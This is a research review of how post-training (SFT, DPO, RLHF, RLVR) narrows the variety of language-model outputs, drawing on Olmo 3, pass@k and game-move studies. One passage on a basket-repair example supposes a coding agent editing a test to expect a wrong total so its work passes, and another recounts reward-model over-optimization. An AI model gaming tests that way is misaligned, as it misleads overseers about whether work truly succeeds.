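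GX-Chen and colleagues ran a small experiment that separates the effect of the objective's optimum from that of the training process. They used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. The closed-form optimum then keeps the base model's odds between the two numbers. Yet across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty collapsed to a single number. Most, but not all, settled on 1, which the base model favoured. Because the optimum cannot reverse the base model's preference when rewards are equal, the training process must have caused the collapse in the runs that settled on 2.

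## The view that training data, not preferences, does the narrowing

A model can also become more uniform by imitating uniform examples, without any preference objective. On this view, SFT causes most of the loss of variety because its examples come from a few sources in a few styles. People then wrongly attribute most of that loss to preference fine-tuning, which comes later. An early reason to take this view seriously was that a widely read 2022 account of mode collapse mistakenly attributed a model's behaviour to RLHF, when OpenAI had trained the model in another way.

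### The text-davinci-002 dispute

In November 2022, a researcher writing as janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, whose title then ended with "due to RLHF". The post compared text-davinci-002, an instruction-following model from OpenAI, with an older base model called davinci. When janus asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 gave almost the same answer every time, often assigning more than 99% probability to a single token. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its choices fairly evenly. Raising the temperature to 1.4 barely changed the answers, and at 1.9 they soon broke down into nonsense.

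Several sources then told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF for this model, but had applied SFT to responses that people rated highly. In a correction, janus admitted discussing the behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months without anyone objecting. The observations still stood, and the post also described two models that OpenAI had optimized too far against a reward model. One, trained for positive sentiment, steered every story to a wedding party. The other, trained to write summaries that a model of human feedback scored highly, wrote every summary to the same template. The correction therefore showed that RLHF was not the only cause of mode collapse, but RLHF could still be one of the causes.

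In March 2023, researchers at Conjecture, where janus had done the work, examined text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. On one of janus's prompts, this model did not show its predecessor's strong bias toward 97. Across four prompts asking for random numbers, the base model code-davinci-002 did not consistently have higher entropy than the two tuned models. The researchers knew of no strong argument that RLHF should cause more collapse than SFT, which usually has no KL penalty, but one such argument is that the RLHF optimum amplifies majority preferences.

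One commenter objected that next-token entropy, the measure used, can stay high even when every story ends at the same wedding, because many wordings lead there. The same commenter had found that text-davinci-003 wrote only sentimental verse, while text-davinci-002 easily changed topic and form. The researchers replied that they had not meant to deny mode collapse. They had also tried comparing the embeddings of whole completions, but gave up because similar completions had distant embeddings. Another commenter noted that the researchers' original baseline, davinci, was not the base of either tuned model, and the researchers added code-davinci-002 as the main comparison. They later acknowledged that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed lower entropy after RLHF.

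Four prompts that each ask for a single number are weak evidence about stories, let alone strategies. Text-davinci-002 is also not a clean example of narrowing without preferences, because it imitated responses that human raters had selected. Suppose a model makes repairs A and B of the shopping-basket program equally often. Raters compare random pairs of its runs and prefer A to B 60% of the time, and the developer trains a new model on the winners. A quarter of the pairs contain only A and half contain one of each, so A makes up 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 55% of the winners. One round of selection raises A's share much less than RLHF at β = 0.1, whose optimum gives A 98%, but repeated rounds or stricter selection would raise it further.

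### What imitation does to variety

SFT minimizes the cross-entropy, the average of −ln q(y) over the example responses y, where q is the model's distribution. If the examples come from a distribution p, this average equals the entropy of p plus KL(p ‖ q). Training cannot change the entropy of p, so SFT ideally produces a copy of p. If the agent corrects the loop in 60% of the example transcripts and restores an old version in the other 40%, the ideal trained agent does each at the same rate.

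The SFT optimum copies the distribution of its training examples, whereas the RLHF optimum amplifies the majority. SFT should therefore narrow a model when the examples are less varied than the model's earlier outputs and broaden it when they are more varied.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The most detailed evidence for this view comes from Karouzos and colleagues, who could track the effect of each training stage because the developers of Olmo 3 released a copy of the model after each stage. They compared 13 versions with 7 billion parameters, all descended from the same base model. Three belong to the Think branch, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and three to the Instruct branch, which answers directly. Both branches went through SFT, DPO and RLVR. The developers made six more by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code,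 instruction-following or a general mixture of tasks.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarizing news, writing programs and stories, and discussing contested values. Most tasks had about 500 prompts. The table shows the change in mean pairwise embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value, averaged over the tasks.

| Branch | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
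|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In the Think branch, almost all of the loss occurred at SFT, where the examples came from only two teacher models. SFT reduced diversity on every task, by 45% to 80%. A difference in sampling temperature could not explain a loss this large, since lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 reduced the base model's embedding distance by only 11%.

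The Vendi score estimates how many completely different responses would be as diverse as a given set. For 16 responses, it was about 3.4 for the base model and about 1.8 for the finished models. The finished Think model scored 1.3 on grade-school mathematics. In story-writing, the Think model's wording became more varied while its responses became more similar in meaning. The length-corrected n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, and the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

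The 93% kept by the models trained only with reinforcement learning is limited evidence that this kind of training is harmless, because most of these models had changed little in other ways too. Their first-attempt accuracy on grade-school mathematics was between 50% and 61%, close to the base model's 56% and far below the finished Think model's 93%. The comparison also includes no model that went straight from pretraining to DPO, so it cannot show how much variety DPO would remove without SFT first.

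Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the Think models gave uniform answers because they reason before answering. They inserted an empty reasoning block, which made the models answer immediately. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, and conclude that the collapse comes from the trained weights, not the reasoning format. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on grade-school mathematics and by 32 on a set of programming problems.

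The results support this conclusion on most individual tasks but not on summarization. With reasoning suppressed, the finished Think model's embedding distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.35. On two sets of news articles, it rose from 0.09 to 0.22 and from 0.09 to 0.17. The summaries also became worse. On the Reddit posts, the share that a judge model preferred to the reference summary dropped from 38% to 13%. Some of the added variety may therefore reflect lower quality, but the claim that suppressing reasoning never restores diversity is still too strong.

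### What the Olmo 3 comparison leaves open

Karouzos and colleagues studied training that other people had designed and did not vary the data themselves. The two branches' SFT datasets differ in the number of teachers, but the Instruct data also leave out the reasoning traces, add function-calling examples and draw on several GPT models. Any of these differences could have affected diversity.

The branches also had different starting points. The developers trained the Instruct branch from the Think model after its SFT stage, rather than from the base model, and the Think model had by then lost 62% of the base model's diversity. The −38 in the table is measured against the base model, so it does not show that the second round of SFT raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base level. This increase fits the idea that broader examples make a model more varied, but retraining a collapsed model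 on almost any new material might have a similar effect. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations.

The study measured only final answers, which limits what it shows about agents. The researchers removed all reasoning before comparing responses, so if a Think model solved a problem with coordinates in one run and classical geometry in another but gave the same short answer, the two runs counted as identical. The models were also small by current standards, and none of the 15 tasks required a long series of actions.

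### Experiments that change the examples

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, provide some of the experimental evidence that the Olmo 3 comparison lacks. They fine-tuned models on synthetic text and varied how diverse its sources were. Text from diverse sources reduced the collapse in the breadth of the models' outputs. The training used no preferences, so the result directly supports the claim that the choice of examples matters.

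SFT can also reduce the range of problems a model solves over many attempts. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang et al., 2025) found that pass@1 rose during SFT on reasoning tasks while pass@k quickly fell, and later reinforcement learning did not restore it. The paper attributes the fall to the model settling on a single line of reasoning and a single answer for each question. The result shows that a harmful drop in pass@k can occur before any preference training, whether or not the model lost methods.

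Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether more examples help. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, asked models for stories beginning "Once upon a time". A judge model labelled each story's location, genre, main character and five other attributes, and the researchers measured variety as the entropy of these labels. Models that fitted the SFT data more closely wrote less varied stories, and adding SFT examples reduced the variety further.

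Springer and colleagues then changed what the model learned from the examples. During pretraining, they placed short notes about topic and content before each document. During SFT, they placed similar notes before each response but did not train the model to predict them, so it learned how to write a good response on a given subject without learning which subjects the SFT data favoured. When generating a response, the model wrote its own notes first and then followed them. On the story test, a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85% of the diversity gap to the base model. Most of the loss of diversity therefore seems to come from copying the choice of subject. Springer and colleagues tested only text, but an agent developer might avoid a similar loss by training a model on how to carry out a repair without training it on which repair to choose.

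More examples had the opposite effect in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, which compares a model's diversity with that of the people it learns from. It uses the collision probability C, which is the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt match, and the ratio R, which is the model's C divided by the human C. If programmers choose equally often between two repairs, the human C is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. A model that chooses one of them 90% of the time has a C of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so R is 1.64. The model is too uniform when R is above 1 and too varied when it is below 1.

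The paper proves that the two collision probabilities can differ by at most √KL(p ‖ q), where p is the human distribution and q the model's. SFT reduces this divergence, so a model that learns its target well enough must also have roughly the target's diversity. At a divergence of 0.01, the collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. At a divergence of 1 or more, the theorem gives no useful limit, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The divergence can easily be that large for long responses, so the experiments are more informative than the theorem.

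In one experiment, four small language models received further SFT on people's answers to three social surveys. Three of the models began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth began near 1. A small amount of SFT raised the fourth model's ratio to 2.2 on one survey, but beyond roughly 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the human level on every survey. Too little data can therefore make diversity worse, even when the data come from a varied population.

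The other experiment with human data used programming problems and compared the structure of programs after removing comments and standardizing names. Before SFT, the four models' diversity ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 times the human level, and all four moved closer to that level after SFT on accepted human solutions. Comparing program structure is closer to measuring strategies than comparing embeddings of prose is, although programmers can also restructure code without changing their method.

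The two papers are compatible if SFT makes a model's outputs more like its training examples. Springer and colleagues used instruction data that were less varied than the pretraining text, so more training made the model narrower. The survey and programming data contained responses from many people, so more training eventually produced human levels of variety. For a coding agent, this suggests that thousands more transcripts from one teacher would reinforce the repairs that teacher uses most, while transcripts from many programmers could add strategies.

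### Chat templates

The format of SFT examples matters as well as their content. Chat models receive each request inside a template, with markers that show where the user's turn begins and where the answer should start. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests with the full template and as plain text. Plain text produced more varied responses in 41 of the 45 model-task combinations. For instance, when Llama-3-8B-Instruct completed short everyday stories, the mean embedding distance was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it.

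The effect does not require preference fine-tuning. One of the five models, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, had gone through SFT only, and its embedding distance on the same stories rose from 0.39 with the template to 0.56 without it. With the template, it was the most varied of the five on all six commonsense and story tasks, as one would expect if preference fine-tuning caused additional narrowing. But this comparison is weak evidence because the models differ in many other ways.

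Each model had the same weights in both conditions, so it must still have been able to produce the additional variety. This qualifies Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that the collapse lies in the weights. The markers may trigger a narrow way of responding contained in the weights, and suppressing the reasoning would not remove the markers. *Mysteries of mode collapse* reports a similar effect: text-davinci-002 chose random numbers much more evenly when the prompt imitated a Python session. Putting the same code into a chat format made the choices less even again.

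Yun and colleagues also trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on one instruction dataset, with and without the template. Training without it increased diversity on all six commonsense and story tasks, by between 4% and 43%, but made book recommendations less varied. The programming score fell, but scores on mathematics and instruction-following did not. Performance fell further when a model was trained with the template but used without it, with accuracy on grade-school mathematics dropping from 39% to 24%.

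Agents often work within strict formats, such as fixed layouts for calling tools. If a format can make a model's stories less varied, it might also make an agent's actions less varied, but Yun and colleagues measured only text.

### What preference fine-tuning still removes

The Olmo 3 results do not fit a strong version of the data view, in which preferences hardly matter. DPO had little effect in the Think branch partly because SFT had left little diversity to remove. It removed 4 of the 38 points remaining after SFT in that branch, or about a tenth, compared with 23 of 62 in the Instruct branch, or more than a third. On six of the 15 tasks, the Instruct branch lost more diversity at DPO than at SFT, with the SFT loss estimated by comparison with the base model. The largest difference was on predicting a short program's output, where the loss was 9% at SFT and 63% at DPO.

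That loss did not reduce the number of problems the model could solve. On the same task, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose from 74% to 85% after DPO. Embedding distance therefore exaggerated any harm here, and it may also exaggerate the harm from the losses at SFT.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the branches to how varied each model was after SFT. DPO has fewer unusual responses to suppress in a model that has already collapsed than in a more varied one. This is plausible, but the preference data also differed. The Instruct branch was also trained on pairs judged by GPT models and on multi-turn conversations, and these data alone could have narrowed it. Kirk and colleagues isolated the preference stage, so their experiment gives cleaner evidence that preferences have an effect of their own.

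Both Olmo 3 branches ended with about the same level of diversity despite their different data. Karouzos and colleagues infer that broader SFT data can delay the loss of diversity but may not raise its final level, and that raising it would require changes to the training algorithm. This inference gives the opposing view considerable support. However, two branches that share an ancestor are limited evidence for a general rule, and one of them had already collapsed before its own SFT began.

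Which training stage appears to reduce diversity also depends on how diversity is measured. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony et al., 2024) tracked diversity through each step of a typical pipeline in a controlled series of models. It measured the diversity of token predictions separately from that of finished outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. Karouzos and colleagues later cited it as attributing the loss of diversity in creative tasks to the reward step, while Yun and colleagues cited it as evidence that SFT alone can reduce diversity.

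To separate the causes, researchers could train agents from one base model on either narrow or broad sets of example runs, then apply preference fine-tuning to half of each group. They would have to sort the resulting runs by strategy, since all the Olmo 3 figures describe final answers. If the agents trained on broad examples kept their strategies after preference fine-tuning, developers could solve most of the problem by choosing better examples. If those agents became as narrow as the others, better examples would not be enough.

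## The view that tuning mostly removes errors and rewording

If fine-tuning removes a base model's useless outputs, such as the forum replies and broken loops in the shopping-basket example, any measure that ignores quality will show a loss of diversity, even if the agent keeps every working repair. Karouzos and colleagues associate the claim that the collapse is "just quality control" with a 2025 paper by Lake, Choi and Durrett. Researchers can test this claim by discarding the bad outputs and measuring how varied the rest are.

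### Programs that run

Shypula and colleagues applied this test to code. They took 108 competitive programming problems and removed the question from each, leaving a description of the input, such as a list of tuples of four real numbers, and a request for a function that processes it. The model chose what to compute, so there was no single correct answer. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt, and the researchers ran every program on a fixed set of test inputs.

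A program was valid if it always ran without an error and returned something. Valid programs were compared by their outputs, so the comparison needed no embedding model or judge, and renaming a variable could not raise the score.

Suppose 12 of an SFT model's 32 programs run and show 10 distinct behaviours. The main score, distinct working programs as a share of all samples, is 0.31. After preference fine-tuning, 26 programs run and show 14 distinct behaviours, so the score rises to 0.44. The tuned model produces more distinct working programs, although more of them repeat a behaviour already shown by another.

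Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in models built on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, which Meta released openly. On the main score, the preference-tuned models were 1.29 standard deviations above the base models and 0.77 above the SFT models. But among valid programs only, the preference-tuned models were 1.31 standard deviations less varied than the SFT models. For that comparison, the researchers used the chance that two valid programs differ, because the main score tends to fall as the number of programs grows.

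The results support the claim about errors better than the claim about rewording. Across all programs, those from preference-tuned models varied less in wording and code structure than those from SFT models, but neither difference was statistically significant among valid programs. Broken programs seem to account for much of the lost variety in wording and structure. The valid programs also became less varied in what they computed.

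It is also unclear how much of the gain came from preferences. DPO models scored 0.39 standard deviations above SFT models, which was not significant, while models trained with reinforcement learning scored 2.49 above SFT models. But the researchers did not compare Tulu models with Meta's own chat models, so every comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning involved Tulu 3, whose developers used automatic checks in the reinforcement learning stage (RLVR). The largest effect is therefore evidence about DPO followed by RLVR.

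Shypula and colleagues also tested creative writing, using 100 story prompts and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They scored each pair of stories by multiplying the two stories' quality ratings, each between 0 and 1, by the judge's rating of how different the stories were. Preference-tuned models scored 1.54 standard deviations above SFT models on this measure, but 2.39 below them on difference alone. The higher combined score does not mean that the good stories stayed as varied as before, because the formula gives quality a lot of weight. If the quality of both stories rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the product of their ratings rises from 0.36 to 0.81, so the difference between them could fall by more than half without lowering the score.

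### Correct answers on Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues made a similar comparison on the six Olmo 3 tasks with automatically checkable answers. They calculated the mean embedding distance among all 16 responses to a prompt, then among the correct responses alone, using only prompts with at least two correct responses. For example, if diversity fell by 0.20 overall and by 0.10 among correct responses, they would attribute half of the drop to genuine narrowing and the rest to the removal of errors.

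They report that 83.4% of the drop persists among correct responses on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as format requirements. They report 57% to 64% for mathematics and, for two sets of short Python problems, 38% (MBPP) and less than 10% (HumanEval).

Some of these percentages do not match the diversity values in the same paper. The table gives those values for the base model and the finished Instruct model, and the share of the drop they imply.

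| Task | Base: all responses | Base: correct only | Instruct: all responses | Instruct: correct only | Share that persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
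| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

The reported percentages and the listed values disagree most on MBPP, where the values imply that 62% of the drop in diversity persists among correct responses and 38% comes from removing errors. The split is almost the same for the finished Think model, so the reported 38% is probably the share from removing errors, mislabeled as the share that persists. On the listed values, most of the drop persists among correct responses on five of the six tasks. Only HumanEval clearly supports the view that tuning mostly removes errors.

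The HumanEval result is uncertain because the averages for the base and tuned models cover different problems. According to the paper's pass@k figures, the base model solved only 14% of the problems in 16 attempts, so few problems could have had two correct programs to compare, and its average covers only the problems that were easiest for it. The tuned models solved nearly all the problems. The same mismatch affects the other tasks, but less severely where the base model often succeeds.

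A measure of code structure gives a similar result. Karouzos and colleagues compared pairs of correct programs by how many syntax-tree fragments they did not share. On MBPP, this distance fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think. On HumanEval, it was 0.59 for both the base model and Instruct, and 0.53 for Think. So the correct MBPP programs became much more alike in structure, which embeddings alone could not establish.

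The mathematics tasks have no equivalent check. Embedding distance falls if a model explains the same method in a more standard way, so some of the narrowing that Karouzos and colleagues call genuine may be rewording. Separating the two would require sorting the correct solutions by method.

The narrowing also had little effect on how many problems the models could solve in 16 attempts. From the base model to the finished Instruct model, the share solved rose from 76% to 81% in algebra and from 50% to 63% in geometry, and it hardly changed on grade-school mathematics or MBPP. The exception was TruthfulQA, where it fell from 29% to 20%.

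Karouzos and colleagues argue that reduced diversity makes majority voting less effective. In their test, a model answers 16 times and the most common answer wins. They compared two models that each got about 49% of algebra problems right on a single attempt. Voting added 15 points for the model with more varied correct responses and 7 for the other. But voting counts only final answers, so two methods that reach the same answer count the same as one method used twice. Voting helps when the correct answer is more common than any one wrong answer, which can happen even if the model uses a single method.

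### When the base model overtakes

The main evidence against this view comes from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Varied failures don't raise this score, so tuning that removed only errors should not lower it.

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set on any given attempt. A tuned model has a 90% chance on 80% of the problems and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 5% of the set on average and the tuned model solves 72%. After 16 attempts, the base model has reached 56%, while the tuned model has levelled off at 80%. The base model overtakes it at 32 attempts and reaches 96% at 64. In this example, tuning removes many errors but also any chance of solving a fifth of the problems.

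Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found crossovers of this kind after RLVR. For mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other researchers had trained without SFT, mostly by rewarding correct final answers. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

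Crossovers also appeared in programming and visual reasoning. The starting models in those experiments had already been instruction-tuned or trained on a stronger model's solutions, so the comparison isolates the effect of RLVR but doesn't show how the trained models compare with raw base models.

A model that makes hundreds of attempts may sometimes reach the right answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to grade-school problems that a model got right in less than 5% of attempts. The base model had solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with valid reasoning in at least one solution. The trained model had also solved 25, 23 of them with valid reasoning at least once. Guessing therefore does not explain the result on these problems. The check was less conclusive on the harder AIME competition problems, where only six or seven per model qualified.

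In their own training run, the success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while pass@256 steadily fell. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's recovered only a little of that drop. A small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model find solutions more efficiently without giving it new ways to reason. On AIME, the base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. They also found that the base model was already likely to produce the trained model's solutions, but they tested this on only two problems, with 16 responses from each model, which is weak support for a general claim about reasoning. The evidence for the crossovers is much broader.

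Imitating a stronger reasoning model had the opposite effect. A model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k tested. SFT can therefore help a model solve more problems when the teacher model is stronger, even though it may also make the model's answers more uniform.

### Replies to the crossover result

All of this evidence concerns RLVR, and the crossover may not occur with preference fine-tuning. An automatic check gives every correct solution the same reward, whereas a reward model may favour one of them. The Olmo 3 study offers a little evidence about preference fine-tuning. In its Instruct branch, DPO lowered pass@16 from 61% to 55% in geometry and from 24% to 21% on TruthfulQA, but raised it slightly on grade-school mathematics and HumanEval. Sixteen attempts may be too few to reveal a crossover. The experiment by Slocum and colleagues went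 up to 128 attempts, but compared versions of DPO with each other.

Even in RLVR, pass@k can fall overall while a model learns to solve new problems, as Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and tracked the problems that its base version had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some of these became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable.

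They argue that training on most problems can do little to raise pass@256. If a problem has success rate p, a small improvement in p raises pass@k at the rate k(1 − p)^(k−1). Suppose a model succeeds in one of eight training attempts, so we estimate p as 1/8. Its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is then already almost 1, and further practice on that problem can barely raise it. But that practice can make the model favour the solutions it already finds most often, which hurts its performance on other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

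Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Ordinary GRPO provides no training signal from such a group, because every attempt's reward equals the group's mean. They gave each failure a negative reward instead, which moves probability away from the failed attempts and towards others. Pass@256 rose above the base model's level on the two harder benchmarks. Discouraging errors can therefore widen the range of problems a model solves, provided training focuses on problems it has not yet solved.

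The researchers turned this into a method called Bayesian Boundary Gating. It gives the most weight to problems where another success would raise pass@k the most and skips problems the model already solves often. The table compares pass@256 under this method and under REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Benchmark | Base model | REINFORCE | Bayesian Boundary Gating |
|---|---|---|---|
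| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The new method avoids the losses, but the evidence that it adds solvable problems is weaker. Its only large gain is 10 percentage points on AIME 2025, which is three of 30 problems. Failing all 256 attempts also doesn't prove that the base model can't solve a problem. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. The base model may therefore already have been able to solve some of the problems that seem newly solvable, though very rarely.

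Some of the improvement in single-attempt scores also comes from how the model presents its answers. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer from any marked position in the response, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. They interpret some of the early gains from RLVR as better instruction-following rather than better mathematics. This supports the view that tuning removes errors, since training can teach a model to put its answer in the right place without changing how it solves the problem.

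Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile the two sides in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They summarize earlier replies, which found that longer training extended the set of problems models could solve on synthetic reasoning tasks, and that models developed new strategies on extremely hard tasks after a long delay. They suggest that this set grows where the base model is weak, because it has little to forget, and shrinks where the base model is strong.

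To examine the mechanism, they trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others, and then trained it further with GRPO. Further training on the common digits reduced pass@k. Training on the rare digits raised pass@k at first, but it later fell as the network forgot the common ones. A network that started from random weights did not lose coverage. This setup let the researchers control what the model had learned earlier, but classifying a digit requires no chain of reasoning. In their experiments with language models, hard problems also helped most in extending what a model could solve, and prolonged training on them could cause forgetting.

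Model size may also matter. *LUMOS* (2026) finds that RLVR's reasoning advantage over SFT narrows substantially between 7 and 32 billion parameters. It suggests that RLVR builds real ability in smaller models and mainly improves sampling efficiency in larger ones. The narrower gap is only indirect evidence for this, because SFT also improved with size.

The dispute was still open in November 2026, when Nguyen and colleagues published their paper. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that RLVR without outside exploration mostly reweights what the model already produces, but *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a planned sequence of training problems can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. Standard RLVR can clearly reduce the number of problems a model solves over many attempts. The experiments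 by Chen and colleagues cast doubt on whether this reduction is unavoidable, but they used a single training set. None of these results establishes a limit for larger models trained for much longer.

### Where the view holds

The view fits tasks where the base model usually fails and the user needs only one good result. HumanEval is the best example, because if a base model rarely writes a correct program, there are few working methods for tuning to remove. The view also fits the open-ended programming tasks if the aim is to collect as many different working programs as possible from a fixed number of samples, but it fits them less well if the user has already filtered out the broken programs and wants the rest to differ.

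The view fits poorly with the results on IFEval, where nearly all of the measured loss of diversity was among correct responses. Removing errors also explains only part of the loss on MBPP and mathematics. The view can also fail when a user can make hundreds of attempts and check each one automatically, because a rare success then matters more than a high average. This may be the case for a coding agent with a reliable test suite.

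For tasks without a checkable answer, the result depends on who judges quality. In the Olmo 3 study, GPT-4.1-mini preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, while the variety of the stories fell by 63%. If the judge favors typical text, as people do, it will give unusual stories low scores, and filtering by those scores will make their loss look like an improvement in quality.

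The same problem can arise with automatic checks. Suppose a base agent makes 32 attempts to repair the basket program. It corrects the loop in eight, restores an old version in four and fails in 20. After tuning, it corrects the loop every time. If the check accepts only repairs that edit the loop, it counts the four restored versions as failures. Both agents then appear to have one valid strategy, and all the lost variety looks like errors that tuning removed. A check that only runs the tests would reveal the lost strategy, but it would also accept an agent that edits the test to expect the wrong total.

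A model can also lose some valid strategies even as its total count rises. If the count goes from 10 to 14, the 14 may not include all of the original 10. Yue and colleagues made this kind of comparison for problems, checking which ones each model could solve. To do the same for strategies, researchers would have to list the valid ones the base model used, including any that the quality check wrongly rejected, and look for each in the tuned model's runs.

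## Whether uniform text means uniform strategy

Most evidence of narrowing comes from text and may not apply to actions. Games are a good place to check because the possible moves are known and a program can work out which are good.

### Moves on a small board

*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on tic-tac-toe and three variants: one on a 15-cell board, one on the corners of two joined cubes, and one on a five-by-five grid where players try to form squares. The researchers gave the model 200 positions from each game and drew eight moves per position, with the model either answering directly or writing out its reasoning first. A solver identified the best moves in each position, although on the largest board it searched only four moves ahead.

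They compared these two modes in the original model and two versions that they had trained further with SFT, across four games and with separate results for familiar and new positions. Reasoning lowered the entropy of the model's moves in 21 of the 24 comparisons, and in the other three both modes were already almost deterministic. It substantially improved accuracy only in ordinary tic-tac-toe. Measures of text diversity would be a poor guide to the diversity of moves here, since the wording of a reasoning trace can vary far more than that of a bare move. Sha and colleagues suggest that reasoning amplifies slight preferences among equally good moves, but they did not test this explanation.

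SFT narrowed play further when the training data showed one best move per position. Accuracy rose, but variety almost disappeared, especially with reasoning. This is unsurprising, because a position with three optimal moves appeared three times in the data, always with the same move as the answer. A model that imitated the data perfectly would never play the other two.

A second dataset had the same positions and the same number of examples, but included every optimal move. With reasoning, the model trained on this dataset was about as accurate on familiar positions as the model trained on single moves, but its moves were much more varied in all four games. Without reasoning, it was often less accurate. This is good evidence that the choice of examples affects which actions a model takes, as the data view predicts.

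The narrowing also appeared in complete games against four programmed opponents, and a higher temperature did little to reverse it. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.8 increased the entropy of whole games by 0.73 for the original model but by 0.09 after SFT on single moves. Changing the prompt also narrowed play, even without training. With an automatically optimized prompt, the original model played somewhat better, but the number of different games in 200 against one opponent fell from 96 to 6.

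The study measured the effect of more SFT on a model that had already gone through post-training. Sha and colleagues call the original Qwen3-8B the "base" model, but their appendix describes it as instruction-tuned. The study therefore didn't test preference fine-tuning or the step from a true base model to a tuned one. Different moves can also be part of the same strategy. A player who opens in each corner of a tic-tac-toe board equally often has 2 bits of action entropy, although the four openings differ only by a rotation of the board.

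### How much variety accuracy allows

A more accurate player has less room for variety, because it makes fewer bad moves. Sha and colleagues calculate how much variety is still possible at a given accuracy. Suppose a position has n legal moves, k of them optimal, and the model plays an optimal move with probability p. Its choice involves two questions: whether the move is optimal, and which optimal or suboptimal move it is. The entropies of the two add up:

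H = h(p) + p × H_optimal + (1 − p) × H_suboptimal

Here h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of the first question, and the other two terms describe the spread within each group of moves. Entropy within a group is highest when all its moves are equally likely, which gives log₂ k for the optimal moves and log₂(n − k) for the rest. The ceiling is therefore

H_max = h(p) + p log₂ k + (1 − p) log₂(n − k)

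For a player with seven legal moves, three of them optimal, and an accuracy of 0.9, the three terms are 0.47, 1.43 and 0.20, so the entropy is at most 2.10 bits. If a second player with the same accuracy always chooses the same optimal move when it plays correctly, the middle term is zero and its entropy is at most 0.67 bits. Both players make errors equally often, so fewer errors cannot explain the difference in entropy.

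The formula also shows how much entropy a model can lose without giving up any good moves. In the same position, the ceiling at an accuracy of 0.5 is 2.79 bits. A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.9 and still plays all three optimal moves equally often loses 0.70 bits.

In the experiments, entropy usually fell quickly in the first few passes through the training data, faster than accuracy rose, and ended well below the ceiling. Models trained on all the optimal moves stayed closer to the ceiling. Much of the loss in variety was therefore unnecessary for the gain in accuracy.

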